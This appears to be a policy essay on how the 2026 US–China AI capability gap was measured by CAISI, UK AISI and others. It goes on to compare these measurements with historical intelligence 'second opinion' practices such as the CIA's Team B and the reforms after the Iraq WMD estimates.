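The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty therefore succeeds half the time, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds on every task by e. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, which for V4's evaluation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Because it estimates both, it can compare models given partly different tests. CAISI gave each of the five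 fields equal weight.

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In its May report, CAISI describes 200 points as tripling the odds, though the exact factor is the square root of ten, about 3.16. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 200 points stronger has a 76% chance and a model 400 points stronger has a 91% chance.

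V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. A difference that large can look small in raw scores. Suppose V4's odds of solving each task are 10 to 1 for half of a benchmark and 1 to 100 for the other half. It will solve about 46% of the tasks. A model with 14 times the odds will solve nearly all the easy tasks but 12% of the hard ones, for a total of 56%.

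CAISI converted points into months by plotting each country's best models by release date, fitting a straight line through each set, and comparing the lines. The American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. If GPT-5.5 marked the American frontier that spring, American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month. V4's statistical margin of error was 28 points either way, about two weeks of progress at that rate. An error in the eight-month estimate is therefore much more likely to come from the choice of tests than from chance.

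### Objections to the eight months

The choice of tests greatly affected the comparison. V4's three poor results accounted for most of the gap between it and Opus 4.6. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning benchmark, and the security puzzles were the only hacking test V4 took, so each could count for as much as a fifth of its result. CAISI had estimated V4's score on the puzzles from a sample of them. The three mathematics benchmarks did little to distinguish the models, because every model in the comparison solved at least 90% of the problems.

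CAISI's best defense is that it chose the whole set of benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI's private tests are also hard to game. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 34 on the private PortBench. This could mean that developers train on public tests, or simply that PortBench is harder and so separates strong models better. The private tests therefore make the eight-month figure more credible, but they don't show that DeepSeek cheated.

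Outsiders cannot check secret questions. CAISI also reached the American models through commercial cloud services, so its private questions passed through computers it did not control, while it ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own servers. In principle, this could have helped American companies train on the questions, but there is no sign that any did.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American companies doing well. The headline of its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, mentioned "Shortcomings and Risks". Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported that the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek's weaker and more expensive to use. The May report, however, found V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven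 benchmarks. CAISI also published the scores on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. Anyone who suspects it of bias can rerun the seven public benchmarks on V4's weights.

A more worrying problem is that CAISI changed its tests between reports. In July it placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, which implies a six-month gap. An official comparing the two reports would conclude that China had narrowed the gap by two months since spring, but much of that apparent gain could come from the change in tests. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and added a hacking benchmark. GLM-5.2 was barely better than V4 on the eight benchmarks both models took. Their scores were within about two percentage points on seven of them, and GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the security puzzles, at 39% to 32%.

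Small choices in the setup also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, and found that scores on those benchmarks were 5% to 10% lower without it. On ExploitBench, a new hacking benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's test in early July and 24% two weeks later in CAISI's joint study with the British government.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and said it would publish the weights by July 27. It reported results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the benchmarks tested either vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

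K3 also did well with users. Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing models, ranked it above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the next day, American AI leaders and policymakers previously "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The lead seemed to disappear partly because the measure had changed. CAISI's spring estimate came from nine difficult benchmarks, while the news about K3 came from users' votes and a ranking of web pages.

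On July 23, a week after the announcement and before the weights were due, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint test. It covered only hacking, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes the limited selection to how Moonshot was hosting the model. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

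The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so it can break into a small, poorly defended network without help. The testers warned that the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

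Both headlines were defensible because K3 was near the frontier at coding and well behind it at hacking. Item response theory gives each model a single ability score, so it can't show this difference. CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking, but K3's position on that scale was based only on ExploitBench and was less certain than the other models' positions.

### GLM-5.3 and its many testers

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, saying the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release immediately. The headline of Axios' report, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), closely matched the company's message. But Z.ai's own results put the model well behind Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos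 5, and completed 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247.

After GLM-5.3's weights were released, several organizations tested it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that the model could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time. They also quote CAISI, which on September 17 called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October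 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, Irregular sells security research, and the American and Japanese governments have their own reasons to worry about China. But each of them ran the model, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than that of the officials who repeated one estimate of Huawei's chip supply. Their tests are still not fully independent. CAISI tests with Inspect, software that UK AISI develops, so a flaw in Inspect could affect both American and British results.

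At the start of December 2026, GLM-5.3 was the latest Chinese model on the list of evaluations published by NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. NIST has since renamed the center CAISSI, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

### Why one gap has so many sizes

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% on public leaderboards. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg's research arm that the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%, also a record low.

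Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. The Index's earlier editions used Arena's ratings, in which the best models score around 1,500. If the 2026 figure does too, 2.7% is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,500 points to every rating would cut the gap to about 1.3% without changing anything about the models.

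CAISI's results for V4 and GPT-5.5 could produce almost any of the published figures, depending on how the gap is measured. The average gap is 2 percentage points on the three mathematics benchmarks and 14 points across all nine benchmarks. The gap is a factor of 14 when expressed as odds and eight months when expressed as time. An official who hears "2%" and "eight months" may think that two experts disagree when both are describing the same models.

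Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones also differ, partly because they measure different abilities. Short coding tasks and work as an agent make up 58% of the index published by the company Artificial Analysis. Using that index, scaling01 calculated that American models had reached K3's level only 1.2 to 1.6 months before K3 came out. Epoch AI's index uses a version of item response theory that estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. K3's preliminary score on that index fell between those of two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, partly because K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on a set of advanced mathematics problems. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI had calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

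Most of these figures are backward-looking, measuring how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A forward-looking gap measures how long Chinese companies will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 projected the trends on Epoch AI's index and expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's April 2026 model, Mythos Preview, in March 2027. That gap of 11 months is about twice K3's backward-looking one, because American models have been improving faster on that index. The forecast depends on the trends continuing.

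| Source | Date in 2026 | Gap | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | spring | 2.7% | public leaderboards |
| CAISI | May | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4, nine benchmarks |
| CAISI | July | about 6 months | GLM-5.2, a changed set of benchmarks |
| UK AISI | July | 4 to 7 months | open and closed models, hacking only |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis data | July | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Kimi K3, mostly coding and agent tasks |
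| scaling01, Epoch AI method | July | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3, general ability |
| China Daily | October | about 3% | performance of top models |

The British figure comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States, though the best open-weight models are Chinese. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it saw the gap narrow on one consistent kind of test. Clark (2026) added in *Import AI 465* that the gap was somewhat longer on tasks with many steps. The institute acknowledged that its setup probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, because its testers did not tune it to get the best out of each model.

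An official judging whether Chinese models will win customers abroad might reasonably use the leaderboards, since customers care about everyday usefulness and price. For hacking, the British figures and CAISI's separate hacking scale are more relevant. Among the overall measures, CAISI's and Epoch AI's are the better guides to general capability because they include harder tasks and account for difficulty. They suggest that the best released Chinese models were about four to eight months behind in mid-2026.

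### What the tests miss

All of this evidence concerns released models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, and the company gave it to selected organizations on April 7, but the public could not use a model about as strong until Fable 5 came out in June. If Chinese companies release their models as soon as they finish them, a comparison of public models in early June would have understated the American lead by up to three and a half months. CAISI can sometimes include American models that the public can't use, as it did with Mythos Preview in its July report, but it has no comparable access to unreleased models from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

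A test score describes a single copy of a model. How many copies a country can run depends on its chips, which the people making estimates have to count by other means. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, so its results don't show how fast or how cheaply the model would run on Huawei's. Scores are also a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with a better prompt or better tools may get better results from the same weights, as happened with Z.ai's prompt.

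Military use is even harder to infer. "Red Lines," a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese models can already support tasks such as intelligence analysis and planning operations, though power consumption and delay have kept armies from using them widely. Huxiu's summary for Chinese readers, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), pairs this judgment with software benchmarks on which the best Chinese models were 5 to 10 percentage points behind American ones. The benchmarks suggest that the models could be useful to an army, but skill at fixing bugs is poor evidence of skill at planning a battle, and the scores don't show whether any unit uses the models, or how well.

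Tests also can't show how a developer reached its score, because copied and invented skills score the same. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported that analysts saw greater efficiency, as well as distillation, as a reason for China's recent progress. The analyst scaling01 tried to date the copying by looking for when Chinese progress accelerated, and found that Chinese progress had outpaced American progress since about August to October 2025. The analyst admitted that the method was weak because catching up is easier than leading and developers can target popular public tests.

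### Gap figures in the arguments of 2026

After the joint test of K3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, wrote online that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States continued to lead. The testers had called their study preliminary and examined only hacking. Someone who read only Lutnick's post would have thought the government had measured K3's overall ability.

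CNAS, which estimated that China was 3 to 12 months behind, used the speed of Chinese progress to argue for faster official assessments and joint action with allies. It wanted the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. CAISI and UK AISI took a week to assess K3, and even then covered only one skill. A three-day deadline would probably give officials less reliable figures just when the developer's own claims are getting the most attention.

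Opponents of export controls can take a narrow gap as proof that the controls failed, while supporters can take it as a reason to tighten them before China catches up. A wide gap may show that the controls work or that they are no longer necessary. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would be little change from CAISI's May estimate of eight months, but a large drop from Artificial Analysis's index, which put K3 less than two months behind. Whether the controls appear to have worked would therefore depend on which measure an official had started with.

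The gap matters most to the argument over slowing down AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer they could use to develop AI more carefully. By September, the two subjects were appearing together in headlines such as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), which continues with a warning that China is closing the technology gap.

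Suppose Congress made American companies wait three months before training a stronger model. If their lead were eight months, they would still be about five months ahead afterward, but if it were a month and a half, they would fall behind. A supporter of the law could cite CAISI and an opponent Artificial Analysis, both accurately. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace during the wait. If much of their progress comes from copying American models, a delay in American releases would slow them too, and the benchmarks don't measure by how much.

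## Second opinions: what happened when governments sought them

Governments that doubt their experts can seek a second opinion. In 1976, the CIA opened its secret files on Soviet nuclear forces to a panel known as Team B and asked whether the evidence supported a more alarming view. After the intelligence failure on Iraq, the American and British governments changed the rules for all their analysts instead of appointing a rival team. Historians can now check much of Team B's work against Soviet records, but hardly anyone has measured whether the later rules made estimates more accurate.

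### How the CIA chose Team B

US intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, then underestimated them for most of the 1960s. In 1966 they forecast that the Soviets would have 800 to 1,200 ICBMs in mid-1976, but the actual number was about 1,600. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent citizens and former officials, thought the estimates were still too complacent. In August 1975 it proposed a *competitive analysis*, in which a second team would get the same question and the answers would be compared. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

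Bush set up panels on Soviet missile accuracy, air defenses and objectives. The name Team B usually means the panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard. Its report, which the CIA later released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), openly described the members as people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, insisted that he had chosen all the team's members himself, with Bush's approval. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that the advisory board took an active part in the selection. Most of the members had worked in government. Daniel Graham had run the DIA until the end of 1975, Jasper Welch was a serving Air Force general, and Paul Wolfowitz worked for the government's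 arms control agency. The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record that Pipes hoped to add Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, who did join.

Team B had twelve weeks to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the agencies thought. The question favored a yes, because a capable advocate can make a good case for a false claim. If such a panel would answer yes 95% of the time when the threat was worse and 90% of the time when it was not, its yes would raise an official's belief that the threat was worse from 50% to about 51%. Wiesner's panel on Soviet cybernetics had deserved more attention because its conclusion cost its members' fields money.

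### What held up and what failed

Team B argued that the agencies relied too much on photographs and intercepts, which showed Soviet weapons but not their purpose. The panel thought analysts had filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans, a mistake it called *mirror-imaging*. Team B itself believed that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that within ten years they might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly.

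In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, compared Team B's claims with what happened. He found that virtually all of its criticisms of the agencies had been wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. Garthoff had helped negotiate the arms agreements that Team B distrusted, but much of his evidence consists of simple counts.

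| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 |
| Work on the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, would continue apace | The Soviet Union never deployed it |
| Soviet civil defense could hold casualties in a nuclear war to under 10 million | By 1980 the CIA expected at least 15 million immediate deaths, even with full evacuation and shelter |
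| The needs of the civilian economy would not limit Soviet strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending, and did not speed it up for nine years |

The panel's reasoning about submarines was worse than any of these forecasts. Soviet scientists had spent years looking for ways to detect American submarines by means other than sound, and US intelligence had seen no working system. Team B found the absence of such a system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. Team B thus went further than analysts in the missile gap years, who had refused to count missing evidence against a threat, and counted it in favor. This breaks the rules of probability, because if finding a working system would have made the threat more likely, failing to find one could not also make it more likely.

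Team B's criticism of past estimates was better founded. The agencies had written in 1964 that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, and they took years to abandon the idea. Team B attributed the mistake to mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But the United States, which also wanted its missiles mainly for deterrence, had itself built more than 1,000 of them, so an analyst who expected the Soviet Union to behave like America would have made a much better forecast. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a CIA review, called the panel's account of the agencies' errors "far too simplistic" but found its central complaint, that the agencies did not put enough work into understanding how Soviet leaders thought, "close to the mark".

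The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of Team B's report and argued that some of the flaws the team named still distort American assessments. That may be true, but it would be a reason to hire people who know the other country well rather than people who fear it.

### A good procedure and a worse number

The Senate committee praised the two technical panels, where outsiders and government analysts had traded arguments and learned from each other. It thought the selection of the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome. It also criticized the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union.

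Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He was defending Team B, but its estimates have since proved inaccurate, as have those of one of the technical panels the committee had praised. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) used Soviet records to work out how accurate the missiles were. The usual measure is the radius within which half the warheads land. In 1974 the agencies put it at no better than 470 meters for the first Soviet missiles that could aim several warheads at separate targets. The accuracy panel disputed this, and later estimates generally used about 400 meters. The Soviet figures were 650 to 700 meters. The agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and the revision increased the error.

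To see why the difference matters, suppose a warhead destroys a missile silo whenever it lands within 400 meters. If half the warheads land that close, two of them have a 75% chance of destroying the silo. If half land only within 700 meters, and the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance falls to about 36%. American planners worried for years about a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could wipe out their land-based missiles. According to Podvig, the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991, a decade after the agencies said it had.

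It is uncertain how much of this the panel caused. Garthoff thinks the agencies changed their accuracy estimates because Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 seemed to go better than expected, but Podvig dates the first revision to just after the panel's challenge. Pipes claimed the panel had a lasting influence on how the agencies wrote about the Soviet Union. Garthoff saw little effect beyond more cautious wording and encouragement for Air Force intelligence, which already agreed with Team B. Air Force intelligence may also have encouraged Team B. Its head, General George Keegan, briefed the panel in 1976, and that December his service attached a dissent to the national estimate that read much like the panel's report. An official who read both could easily have taken them for independent opinions.

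Team B probably had more influence outside the agencies. Its conclusions leaked within weeks, despite Bush's orders, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said a year later that its main idea had gone "from heresy to respectability". In 1981 Pipes joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff.

Moynihan also made the best argument for choosing a second team by its views. A similar panel on the missile gap, he wrote, would have consisted of people who doubted the gap, and they would have been right. The purpose was to attack the official position, so the members had to disagree with it. But to pick the right critics, an official has to know in advance which way the estimate is wrong. In 1976 the board's members assumed that the agencies were still making the mistake of the 1960s, but on missile accuracy the agencies were already making the opposite mistake. The Senate committee's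 answer was to keep using outside critics but choose them from a range of opinions.

### New rules after Iraq

In December 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence and told the director to ensure that agencies produced alternative analysis where appropriate. The following March the WMD Commission said policymakers should press analysts, "sometimes to the point of discomfort", and did not consider this political interference. But questions help only if the person asking knows where to probe. In 2002 officials had asked for more about Iraq's mobile laboratories and received more articles based on Curveball.

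The intelligence community adopted formal analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised them in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgments. The 2015 version also assigns probability ranges to words, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. A companion rule, Directive 206, requires analysts to cite the reports they rely on. If the 2002 estimate had included such citations, and readers had been allowed to see them, they could have noticed how many led to one man. An agency that withdraws a report can also use the citations to find the papers that relied on it.

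British investigators found some of the same faults. Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, chaired the Committee of Privy Counsellors that produced the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). According to the Arms Control Association, the committee faulted an "over-reliance" on questionable human sources, which MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had not checked properly. The committee found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to the Acronym Institute.

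In September 2002, MI6 withheld a new report on Iraqi weapons from Brian Jones, the Defence Ministry's senior expert on the subject, and his staff because it considered the report too sensitive. Jones's superiors saw the report and treated it as a reason to overrule his doubts about a public dossier. Butler's committee observed that the few people in the government able to judge the report professionally had never seen it. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because the chain of sources behind it had been discredited.

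The British government followed up with *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), a paper on carrying out the conclusions. The government also created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to set standards across departments.

### Did the rules make estimates more accurate?

No government has published a comparison of its forecasts before and after these reforms. The closest study, by Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues in 2019, tested whether people could apply the American standards consistently. Fifteen trained raters used them to grade 64 reports on fictional problems. The raters disagreed too much for a single rater's grade to be reliable, so the researchers recommended using at least three. They did not test whether reports with high grades were more often right. The experiment on competing hypotheses, a technique the agencies recommend, found no clear benefit.

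Individual cases are only slightly more informative. In 2005 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons, but in 2007 they judged that it had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003. The 2007 judgment has mostly held up. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran's coordinated effort took place before the end of 2003, though some activities continued until 2009. But the agencies had new information in 2007, so the better estimate may have had little to do with the new standards.

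In 2011 the National Counterterrorism Center had a small team re-examine the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Some CIA officers put the chance at 95%, while the second team, which had no new data, went as low as 40%. Bin Laden was there, so the team's doubts made the estimate less accurate in this instance, though a single case is not enough to judge whose probabilities were better in general. The team did show President Obama that reasonable people could read the same evidence very differently.

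Israel has the longest experience with a permanent *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against the accepted view. Its military intelligence service set up an office for this after the surprise attack of October 1973, and still had one when Hamas launched its surprise attack in October 2023. *The New York Times* reported that an analyst in the signals intelligence unit had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise matched a captured invasion plan. Her superior praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Having the office did not help her much, though any failures it may have prevented would be hard to see.

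An assigned devil's advocate may also be less useful than a sincere dissenter. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought of more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when a member was assigned to disagree. This supports Moynihan's case for sincere critics. Answering such critics may make people think harder even when the critics are wrong, so officials could use a panel like Team B to improve the agencies' arguments without counting its conclusion as a second vote.

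### Matching the remedy to the error

Second opinions had mixed results partly because governments used remedies that could not fix the errors they faced. A devil's advocate questioning an estimate based on Curveball can point out that the evidence is thin, but only someone who can trace the reports will discover that they all come from one source.

| Remedy | Error it can fix | Where it worked, or would have | Main cost |
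|---|---|---|---|
| A second qualified specialist | Single point of failure | Someone who knew the Nasser 81 rocket could have corrected the Army's analysts | Takes experts from other work |
| A team with different data or training | Correlated error | CIA economists corrected the bomber forecast from tail numbers | Such people are hard to find and clear |
| Tracing claims to their origin | Echo | Curveball's almost 100 reports | May expose secret sources |
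| New collection | Everyone lacks the same fact | The Corona satellites ended the missile gap | Slow and expensive, and weak on intentions |
| Critics who sincerely disagree | Untested assumptions | Team B's complaint about understanding Soviet thinking | Invites a foregone conclusion |

A second specialist does little to correct the first one's mistakes if both trained in the same place and read the same papers. More opinions also can't make up for missing evidence, and no amount of debate in 1960 would have shown where the Soviet missiles were. An official can often tell whether the problem is shared background or missing evidence by asking the experts what would change their minds. If they all name the same missing evidence, such as a photograph, getting it would help more than another opinion.

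### What a second opinion costs

When there are few specialists, giving one claim a second check takes time that could go to checking another claim for the first time. Suppose four analysts can each check ten claims a week, 40 claims arrive, and one in four is false. If each analyst catches 80% of the false claims they check, and each claim gets one check, they will catch eight of the ten false claims. If two analysts check every claim, they will get through only 20 claims and catch about five false ones. But a false claim has only a 4% chance of getting past two independent checks, compared with 20% for one. So it makes sense to reserve second checks for the few claims on which a decision depends, such as those about the tubes and Curveball's laboratories in 2002.

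Secrecy limits who can give a second opinion. Governments can clear outsiders temporarily, as the CIA did for Team B, but this favors people who already have clearances and so often share the insiders' training. SCSP, which wants more technological intelligence, complains in *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* that current security practices keep out many qualified candidates who have lived in China. Those practices protect against spies, but they also exclude people whose errors might have differed from everyone else's.

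More opinions also give officials more to choose from. If each of three teams independently has a 20% chance of wrongly giving the answer an official wants, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will. The official can then cite that team and ignore the others. Administration officials could choose in a similar way between low and high figures for Huawei's output in 2025. One defense is to settle the question, the members and the method before anyone knows the answer, and to put every commissioned opinion in the record.

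Analysts also need to be able to disagree with their readers safely. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard removed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy. Weeks earlier, the Council had contradicted President Trump's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. Gabbard's office accused the two of politicizing intelligence, and critics accused her of the same. Whoever was right, analysts elsewhere could conclude that dissent was risky.

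### What governments have set up for AI

| Measure | Status | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of foreign models | In force since 2025 | Single point of failure, for released models |
| More intelligence collection on foreign AI projects | Administration policy since July 2025 | Missing information |
| Pentagon committee on future AI | Law since December 2025 | Few people looking far ahead |
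| Risk analysis before AI export licenses, and staff fellowships at companies | Proposed in the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill | Late advice and lack of expertise |
| Techno-economic intelligence center | Proposal | Scattered or missing expertise |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Announced in September 2026 | Missing information |

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it its present mandate, which is to assess the capabilities of American and foreign AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. The mandate is easier to change because the department set it, rather than Congress.

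In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on the intelligence agencies to collect more information on advanced foreign AI projects and share it with CAISI and others. It also called for regular comparisons of how far American and rival security agencies have adopted AI. The Senate committee had recommended similar comparisons of the two sides in 1978, after Team B. If the new comparisons have produced results, they are not public. The defense authorization act that Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, whose tasks include studying what rivals may achieve.

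Before DeepSeek, SCSP had proposed a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center to serve as an economic "nerve center" for policymakers. After R1, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposed building a center from an existing small office under the Director of National Intelligence, with power to analyze all kinds of intelligence, plan collection and deal with companies. Instead, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40%.

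A center would help most with collection and industry contacts. It could do harm if it became the only office other agencies asked about Chinese AI, an arrangement Fernandes found damaging. A center that distributed evidence and left each agency to write its own judgment would avoid most of that harm.

The fellowships in the Senate bill would bring knowledge from companies into the agencies, where analysts could apply it to classified material, but they would not give outside researchers access to classified work. An engineer who understands DeepSeek's papers better than anyone at the CIA would still need a clearance to see what the CIA has collected about the company.

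Talking to the Chinese government is the easiest way to get information about its AI capabilities, but that information is the hardest to trust. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published no findings about each other's capabilities. In September 2026, Washington announced a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Incident reports could be unintentionally informative, because a government that reports an accident with a model reveals that the model exists. General claims of progress deserve the same skepticism as Khrushchev's boasts.

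Cold War arms control shows how talks can produce better estimates. After the 1972 agreement froze the number of Soviet missile launchers, American analysts no longer had to guess how many there would be, and satellites could confirm that the limit held. The agreement did not limit warheads, and from 1978 to 1985 even the lowest American forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high. An agreement on AI might likewise improve estimates of whatever it limited, such as the size of data centers, if each side could check the other's compliance. By early December 2026 the two governments had announced no such limit.
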